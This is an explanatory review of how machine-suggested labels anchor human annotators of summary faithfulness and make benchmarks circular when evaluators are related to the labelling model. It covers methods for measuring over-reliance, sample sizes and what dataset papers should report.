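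But a suggestion can also change someone's answer because the task is difficult. Agreement among UniSumEval's annotators was low when they saw no machine label, so many of their judgements were evidently open to influence. Some sentences, such as those that Ding and colleagues found to depend on outside knowledge, are also ambiguous in the same way the topics were.

Even a few copied mistakes can have a large effect when errors are rare. In the worked example, only 24 of 1,000 labels are wrong, but the first evaluator's measured recall is 22 points too high.

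In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion had no correlation with how well human annotators agreed on a task, so high agreement between people is not much reassurance. The labels came entirely from models, so the study does not measure what happens when people review them.

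The two summary benchmarks give mixed evidence. Lee and colleagues avoided the most direct circularity by not testing Claude 2.1 as an evaluator on the labels it had influenced. All the LLM-based evaluators they tested ran on GPT-4-turbo. They concluded that these mostly did much better than older evaluators, which answer questions about the text or test whether one passage implies another. If GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1 tend to make the same mistakes, the labels exaggerate that advantage. Shared mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap, because the best LLM-based method had correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 with the human faithfulness scores across nine kinds of text, while several of the older evaluators' correlations were negative.

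In MSumBench, the assistant, Llama-3.1-70B, came last as an evaluator. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* also ranks it sixth as a summarizer for faithfulness in both English and Chinese, behind all the other LLMs. These low rankings don't rule out circularity, which can distort a result without putting the assistant first.

### Why machine-made labels can't validate a machine judge

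Researchers who study search engines have debated circularity since at least *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023). They work on a related task, labeling how relevant a passage is to a query. The debate intensified after the organizers of the 2024 TREC track, which also produced the citation checks, concluded that an LLM tool called UMBRELA could replace human judges. It ranked the competing search systems in nearly the same order as people did.

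Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagree in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They argue that grading passages for relevance is the same task as ranking them, so a developer can build the grading tool, or something close to it, into a search system. The test would then compare the tool with itself, and the system would get a nearly perfect score however useful its results were. They maintain that only human judgements can serve as a gold standard, because search systems are meant to be useful to people.

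The argument applies directly to faithfulness. A model that supplies a reference label and a model under test both judge whether the source supports a sentence. If they agree, they may both be right or may both have made the same mistake, and the score is the same either way.

To show the effect, Clarke and Dietz took the 60 best systems in the track and used UMBRELA's grades to reorder each system's results. They compared rankings of the systems with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

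| | Original systems | Systems reordered with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau between UMBRELA's ranking and people's, top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems ranked in opposite orders, top 60 | 8% | 18% |
| Kendall's tau, top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 according to UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 according to people. A developer who relied on UMBRELA would think there was almost nothing left to improve.

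The effect on rankings is less clear than the effect on scores. UMBRELA's ranking of the top 20 systems already differed a good deal from the human ranking, and the reordering increased the difference only slightly. Clarke and Dietz also report a tau of −0.40 for the top five, but that figure is based on only ten pairs of systems and 27 human-judged queries. Reordering every system with the same tool also makes the systems more alike, which would make them harder to rank in any case.

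People did find the reordered results better than the originals, so an automatic evaluator can improve a system and still be unsuitable for measuring it.

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) doubt that adding human annotators makes assisted labels independent of the LLM. They describe a "rubber-stamp effect", in which reviewers become passive and the labels increasingly reflect the machine's opinion. UMBRELA's grades involved no people, but the TREC organizers also tried having people correct them. This did not bring the ranking of systems any closer to the one from fully human judgements. Rubber-stamping would produce that result, but so would automatic grades that needed little correction.

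Dietz and colleagues also quote a warning from the researcher Ian Soboroff that using an LLM to write reference labels means "setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance". Assisted labels raise the ceiling a little, because people correct some of the model's mistakes, but the ceiling becomes a more serious problem as models improve. Much newer models will find errors that Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, missed. Wherever UniSumEval's annotators accepted those misses, the benchmark will count the newer models' correct answers as mistakes.

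### Unassisted labels are wrong too

The best reply to Clarke and Dietz is that people working alone also make many mistakes, and that models can find some of those mistakes. Zhang and colleagues confirmed errors in summaries that annotators had called faithful. In a related task, marking errors and propaganda in text, *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed a sample of 108 human annotations and judged only 45.3% of them correct, about the same share as for the models' annotations.

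In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong labels in four datasets that record whether one text supports another. They took 160 examples from each dataset, had four language models label them, and combined the models' answers. Where the combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers relabeled the example without seeing either label.

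For the summarization dataset, the models disagreed with 39.4% of the original labels, and the researchers concluded that 16.9% of all the labels were wrong. The original annotators were therefore wrong in about 27 of the 63 disputed cases, and the models in the other 36. The models were right about disputed labels more often when they were confident. Across the four datasets, when they disagreed with a label with over 95% confidence, they were right more than two thirds of the time.

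This method has its own circularity. Nahum and colleagues changed a label only when the models had given a different one and the researchers agreed with it. Every correction therefore raised the combined models' score, while any mistake the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 both helped find the errors, and among nine systems GPT-4 rose from third to first and PaLM 2 from sixth to third.

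That is probably only part of the explanation, because GPT-4o gained almost as much without taking part in the search. Its score for separating supported from unsupported texts rose from 0.81 to 0.91, and GPT-4's rose from 0.81 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DeBERTa, a smaller model, fell from second place to eighth. It had been trained on other examples from the same datasets, with their original labels, so its earlier rank may have come partly from reproducing the annotators' mistakes, which would also be circular.

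The cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact mentioned earlier comes from an audit by Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), reported in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They drew 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including TofuEval and RAGTruth, and used language models to select 344 with doubtful labels. Reviewing these by hand, they found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous cases and 68 cases where the models were mistaken. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of evaluators. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second place to fifth. The comparison excluded the four models that had flagged the examples, to avoid favouring them.

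However, their reviewers were less independent than Nahum and colleagues'. They read a model's reasoning and decided whether it was correct, much like checking a machine label with a rationale. In the examples from AggreFact-CNN and TofuEval, the number labelled unsupported fell from 147 to 85. The original annotators may have raised many false alarms, as TofuEval's linguists often did. Some reviewers may also have been too easily convinced by a plausible argument. Two reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of cases in the first round, so many decisions were evidently difficult.

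Ding and colleagues first had people label the sentences without seeing any model's verdict. They then ran five language models, and annotators reviewed their labels wherever any of the models disagreed. But GPT-5 was one of the five models and had also written some of the summaries, so its output was used to check labels on its own summaries.

These studies show that unassisted labels are not a gold standard, but not that assisted labels are equally good for testing evaluators, because the kind of mistakes in the labels matters as well as the number. Suppose the annotators in the worked example had worked alone and also missed 24 errors, but at random. The evaluator with the assistant's blind spots would catch about 53 of the 76 errors on the list, so its measured recall would be the correct 70%. All three evaluators would also be ranked correctly. In practice, hard sentences mislead both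 people and machines, so human mistakes are never completely independent of the evaluators' mistakes.

### Which results are most at risk?

Rankings of evaluators are the most vulnerable to errors in assisted labels, especially when the leading systems are close together and one of them is related to the assistant. In the worked example, a weaker evaluator can overtake a better one when 2.4% of the labels are wrong. A large gap between two evaluators is more reliable, as long as neither has much in common with the assistant.

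Assisted labels can also distort the measured error rates of summarizers. In the worked example, the summaries appear to have errors in 7.6% of sentences when the true figure is 10%. If the assistant misses the same share of errors in every summarizer's work, all the measured rates will be too low, but the summarizers will still be ranked correctly. The share may differ between summarizers, though. *Verify with Caution* (2025) reports that automatic evaluators are inconsistent in how they misestimate the accuracy of different systems.

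In UniSumEval, slight leniency by the assistant, Claude 2.1, towards its own summaries could have affected a close result. Claude 2.1 also had the highest faithfulness score as a summarizer, 97.4% against 96.8% for GPT-4-turbo. Suppose both made errors in 4% of sentences, and Claude 2.1 missed 30% of GPT-4-turbo's errors but 45% of its own. If annotators accepted 80% of those misses, the measured error rates would be 3.0% for GPT-4-turbo and 2.6% for Claude 2.1, which would account for most of the 0.6-point lead. Nobody has measured whether Claude 2.1 missed a larger share of its own errors. Lee and colleagues did check its work with Llama 3, which found an error in at least one summary for 98.4% of the texts that Claude 2.1 had selected. But each text had nine summaries, some by weak models, so the two could easily agree that a text had an error somewhere and still disagree about individual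 sentences. The 13-point gap between Claude 2.1 and the older model BART is far too large for such leniency to explain.

Models trained on assisted labels can learn to miss the same errors as the assistant. In the worked example, the assistant missed 30 errors, and the labels mark 24 of them as faithful. If those errors are similar, such as changed prepositions, a model trained on the labels will learn that such changes are usually acceptable. Random labeling mistakes would be less harmful, because the correct labels on similar sentences would outnumber them.

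Nahum and colleagues removed or reversed the training labels that their combined LLMs had confidently rejected, and models trained on the resulting data improved by up to 4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen labels did not help. Part of the improvement may be circular, because the same LLMs had also helped choose which test labels to correct.

The problem can grow if a project uses the trained model as its next assistant, or gives the current assistant the annotators' corrections as examples. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that anchored corrections then contaminate the signal meant to improve the judge. In the worked example, the assistant would learn from 6 corrections, while the 24 misses that annotators accepted would go back to it as confirmed answers.

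## How can a project use machine labels and still measure human judgement?

If every annotator sees a machine label before answering, the dataset contains no record of what people would have said without it. Researchers can keep such a record and still use machine help, but the help then usually saves less time.

### Answering before seeing the label

The simplest safeguard is to hide the machine label until the annotator has answered. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt*, on a related task at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators read short texts in 11 languages and decided what each implied about its speaker, such as whether the speaker was an adult or a vegetarian. They saw a model's answers only after giving their own. A senior expert then audited random cases and reviewed some of the disagreements between annotator and model, keeping the annotator's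 answer unless there was clear evidence against it.

The model was useful as a second reader. In the company's earlier routine labelling, people had seldom applied a label wrongly, but they had missed about half of the cases for many labels. The true share is probably lower, because the sample deliberately included many cases where people and a model disagreed, and the labelling rules had changed since then.

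Gao and colleagues did not test whether the order mattered, and they could not measure agreement between annotators because each language had only one. Their annotators were also not fully independent of a model, since GPT-4o had helped the experts find the patterns they based the new rules on.

Experiments on related tasks have varied when people see the machine's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 crowdworkers to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a photograph of a meal. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. In some conditions people saw the suggestion at once, and in others they had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds.

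When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the other three conditions combined. But people in those three conditions still found the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI. The three conditions did not differ significantly from one another, so answering first may work no better than a short delay.

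In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied when 19 veterinary radiologists saw an AI's answers. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the image, and eight saw them only after giving their own.

| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
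| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement among radiologists (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The two accuracy rows cover only the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree, and the differences in accuracy are uncertain because there were so few radiologists. Still, they fit the other results. People who saw the AI's answer first followed it more, whether it was right or wrong, and agreed with each other more.

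The radiologists who answered first made little use of the AI, changing only 70 of their 10,560 judgements. When they disagreed with it, they changed their minds only about 5% of the time, although it was more accurate (94% against 90%). Answering first did not slow them down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but it saves little or no time compared with working alone.

Having people answer first does not always keep a machine's label from influencing their final answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 150 people read testimony from three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the wrong verdict in the last case. In that case, 66% of the people who answered before seeing the AI's verdict were correct, compared with 37% of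 those who answered afterwards.

When the first group then saw the AI's wrong verdict and could confirm or change their answer, their accuracy fell to 43%, not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the AI's verdict first. Few adopted the AI's verdict. The published counts imply that most of those who ended up wrong had chosen "medium". A larger experiment with 260 people and nine cases also found no benefit in the assisted answers.

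Projects should therefore save each annotator's first answer and never overwrite it with a revised one. These first answers can serve as unassisted labels for testing evaluators. When an annotator and the model disagree, a third person can decide without knowing which answer is the model's, as Agudo and colleagues suggest in outline.

If a project can't have people give a full answer before they see the label, it could at least show them the source first. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries affected people's ratings more when shown before user reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same effect in either position.

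### Letting people decide what matters

Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), objects both to having people verify a model's proposals, which invites rubber-stamping, and to leaving them to label long answers alone, which makes them tired and inconsistent. Dietz's prototype, a tool for evaluating answers from AI search systems, has people choose the criteria and a model apply them:

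1. An expert reads the systems' answers in random order, with the names of the systems hidden, and highlights an important passage or writes a note about it.
2. The expert marks the point as something that an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. A language model rewrites the note as a standard question. A note about avocados and crime in Mexico becomes a question about how rising demand for avocados has contributed to crime there.
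4. The model shows which answers match the question, and the expert can reword it if it matches too many or too few.
5. The model grades every answer on every question, and the expert inspects the resulting ranking of systems.

This approach would suit checking summaries for completeness better than checking them for faithfulness. People can list a report's key facts and have a model look for them in each summary. But nobody can anticipate every unsupported claim a summarizer might make, so questions about things to avoid would catch only the errors that someone had already seen or imagined.

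Dietz reports no experiment on whether the prototype reduces anchoring or saves time. The model could also influence people in the later steps, because experts see its matches before they settle the wording of a question and can change the weights after seeing how the systems rank. Since the final grades come from the model, a project would still need people to grade a sample without seeing the model's answer.

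### Labelling independently, then looking for missed errors

A model can also help after people have finished labelling on their own. For StorySumm, Subbiah and colleagues merged the errors found by three groups who worked separately. The first group were freelancers who labelled without help and cost $100 each. The second were the researchers themselves, whose review took about ten hours in total. The third were freelancers who read possible errors suggested by GPT-4 and wrote why they agreed or disagreed with each one. The researchers later removed the third group's false alarms.

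| Who judged the summaries | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers without help | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers without help | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The zeros are there by definition, because the researchers counted an error as real if either unassisted group flagged it. Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions found the most errors, including some in six summaries that both other groups had passed. They also accepted many bad suggestions, partly because the prompt required GPT-4 to name a possible error in every summary, even the faithful ones.

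Other kinds of help did worse. In a trial on 33 of the summaries, Subbiah and colleagues had freelancers give one verdict per summary. The freelancers worked alone, with a critique by Claude, or with a possible error from GPT-4 and arguments for and against it.

| Help shown | Unfaithful summaries found (of 25) | Faithful summaries passed (of 8) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 74% |
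| Claude's critique | 9 | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-4's possible error, with arguments on both sides | 16 | 5 | 63% |

This trial is one of the few to compare assisted and unassisted judgements of summary faithfulness itself, but it is very small. The difference in how often judges passed faithful summaries comes from three summaries. Only four or five freelancers judged in each condition, so the results may reflect differences between those individuals more than the effect of the help. Even so, a plausible critique does not guarantee better judgements.

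Labelling independently and then looking for missed errors takes more work than either step alone, and these stories averaged only 767 words. A project that uses this procedure should record who or what found each error, so that anyone testing an evaluator related to GPT-4 can leave out the errors that GPT-4 supplied.

### Measuring reliance

A project that shows labels first can still measure how much they affect people. It needs two rates:

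- over-reliance rate = wrong labels accepted / all wrong labels
- under-reliance rate = right labels rejected / all right labels

Beck and colleagues use the same measures and call them undercorrection and overcorrection. You can't calculate either one from the override rate. For example, suppose two annotators each review 1,000 machine labels, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
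|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted | 15 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Right labels rejected | 19 of 950 | 49 of 950 |
| Over-reliance rate | 30% | 90% |
| Under-reliance rate | 2% | 5% |
| Override rate | 5.4% | 5.4% |

To measure how much machine labels influence annotators, a project can have different people judge the same sentences with and without labels, and decide at random who sees them. This comparison is needed because people who accept a wrong label might have made the same mistake without it. Suppose annotators accept 30% of wrong labels, but annotators who see no label give the same wrong answer for 20% of those sentences. The labels then account for only 10 of the 30 percentage points.

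A project that collects first answers can instead count how often people switch to the machine's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a measure of this kind for pathologists' numerical estimates, on a scale from 0 (the pathologist kept their own estimate) to 1 (they adopted the AI's). The average was 0.51, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. But a label shown after people answer may influence them less than one they see from the start, so the switching rate probably understates the anchoring in an interface like UniSumEval's.

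**Planted wrong labels.** Planted mistakes should look like the evaluator's real ones, unlike UniSumEval's attention checks, which used random sentences. Researchers could take a sentence with a confirmed error, such as "The library stands beside the park", label it "no error", and have a model write a rationale for that label. They should also label some faithful sentences as errors, to see whether people accept false alarms. Before releasing the data, they need to replace the answers to these items with the known correct ones.

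Planted mistakes may change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with a known T and feedback helped students find more Ts in the ordinary displays. Later experiments suggested that the added displays worked by making the target seem more common and helped mainly with targets that resembled the planted ones.

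Annotators who meet many planted mistakes may check more carefully than usual, which would improve the labels but lead the project to underestimate how much annotators normally over-rely on the machine. A few planted mistakes may have little effect. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect on how people treated later suggestions.

To count the evaluator's natural mistakes, experts need to relabel a random sample of sentences without seeing its label or the annotator's answer. The sample must include sentences where the evaluator and the annotator agreed, which the TREC re-check left out.

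Even a small number of expert errors can distort the result. Suppose a machine labels 1,000 sentences and gets 50 wrong, and experts misjudge 2% of the sentences at random. The experts would wrongly reject 19 of the 950 right labels and overlook 1 of the 50 wrong ones, leaving a list of 68 supposedly wrong labels. If annotators accept 30% of the labels that really are wrong and 98% of those that are right, they will accept about half of this list, so the project would measure over-reliance at about 50% when the true rate is 30%. A second expert should therefore judge every sentence on the list, mixed with others so that they can't tell which ones are in dispute.

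### How many sentences are enough?

The precision of an over-reliance rate depends on the number of wrong labels, not on the number of sentences. For a measured rate *r* and *n* wrong labels, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

If 5% of labels are wrong, 1,000 sentences contain 50 wrong labels. A measured over-reliance rate of 30% then has a margin of error of 13 points, so the true rate could be from about 17% to 43%. Under-reliance can be measured much more precisely because 950 labels are right. A measured under-reliance rate of 2% has a margin of error of less than one point.

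Better evaluators make fewer mistakes to learn from. The table assumes a measured over-reliance of 30% throughout.

| Machine labels that are wrong | Wrong labels in 1,000 sentences | Margin of error | Sentences needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9 points | 3,200 |
| 5% | 50 | 13 points | 6,500 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 points | 16,100 |
| 1% | 10 | 28 points | 32,300 |

Someone has to relabel all these sentences to find the wrong labels. TofuEval's linguists took 36 minutes to check five summaries. At that pace, with four sentences per summary, one expert would need 30 hours for 1,000 sentences and 195 hours for 6,500. If the evaluator is wrong 1% of the time, reaching a margin of five points would take one expert almost 1,000 hours.

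These are minimum figures, because judgements by the same person, or about the same source, tend to resemble each other. Beck and colleagues allowed for this when planning their experiment by assuming it would increase the variance by 25%. The same allowance would raise the margin of 13 points to 14. For the same reason, having three annotators review the same 50 wrong labels provides less information than dividing 150 different ones among them.

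Comparing two arms takes more data than measuring one rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30%, a study needs about 290 wrong labels in each arm. If 5% of labels are wrong, the study needs about 5,800 sentences, each judged both with and without labels.

Getting enough wrong labels takes less expert time if researchers plant them, because experts need to confirm the answers only for the sentences that the researchers alter. Three hundred planted mistakes would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. A reasonable compromise is to estimate over-reliance mainly from planted mistakes, with only a few shown to each annotator, and to use a smaller blind sample to check whether people treat the evaluator's natural mistakes similarly.

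### Do people check less carefully when errors are rare?

If people grow less careful as evaluators improve, measurements of over-reliance made with an older model will underestimate over-reliance on a newer one. The evidence that people grow less careful comes mainly from image-searching tasks, which are only loosely related to checking summaries.

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) also had people look for a T among similar shapes. A simulated model drew a box around the letter it identified as the T, and the researchers varied its accuracy from 50% to 95%. People were less likely to notice the model's mistakes when it was very accurate. They were also much worse at finding a target the model had missed than at rejecting a box around the wrong letter. In a faithfulness check, a wrong "no error" label is like a missed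 target, because nothing on the screen shows the annotator where to look.

Rare targets are hard to find even when no machine is involved. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when at most 10% of images contain a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets. Experts have the same problem. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians reading mammograms missed cancers when 1% of cases had cancer but found those same cancers when 50% did. Under 10% of the sentences in UniSumEval contain an error, and errors that a good evaluator misses are rarer still.

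Research on automation is more mixed. In a study described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people noticed more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, but at every level of reliability they noticed fewer than people doing the task by hand. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. People using reliable automation could therefore accept more of its rare mistakes while also rejecting too many of its correct answers.

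Annotators may be affected less than people searching images, because an annotator always reads the summary sentence, while someone looking for a T can stop before inspecting every shape. But annotators can still stop searching a long source early, and a "no error" label gives them a reason to.

The final labels can become more accurate even if over-reliance rises. Suppose an evaluator is wrong on 10% of sentences and people accept 30% of its mistakes. Its mistakes will then appear in 3% of the final labels. If a newer evaluator is wrong on only 2% of sentences, that share falls to 1.2%, even if people accept 60% of its mistakes. Over-reliance measures how well people check the evaluator, so the accuracy of the final labels needs a separate estimate.

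### What a dataset paper should report

Subbiah and colleagues recommend publishing results with both the merged labels and the original annotators' labels, so that readers can see how the choice affects the scores of automatic evaluators. For a dataset that used machine labels, readers need to know several other things:

- **What annotators saw.** The paper should give the evaluator's exact version and prompt, describe the label, rationale and highlights, and state whether they appeared before or after a first answer.
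- **Every judgement.** The data should include the machine label, each annotator's first and final answers, and any later correction, not just the majority vote.
- **An unassisted comparison.** Agreement with and without machine labels should come from the same sentences, with the number of sentences and annotators and a margin of error.
- **Reliance.** Readers need the counts of right and wrong labels that people accepted and rejected, separately for "no error" labels and error flags.
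- **Expert checks.** The paper should explain how the researchers chose the sample, what they hid from the experts, and how often the experts disagreed.
- **Planted mistakes.** It should give their number, type and detection rate, and confirm that the published labels are the correct ones.
- **Time and cost.** Working times with and without help show whether the machine labels saved anything.
- **Relationships between models.** If researchers use the labels to rank evaluators, they should identify any that are related to the assistant and also report scores on the unassisted labels.

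The individual judgements matter most, because other researchers can use them to calculate agreement and override rates, and to measure reliance by having new experts relabel the sentences. If a dataset contains only final labels, nobody can later separate the annotators' own judgements from those they took from the machine.
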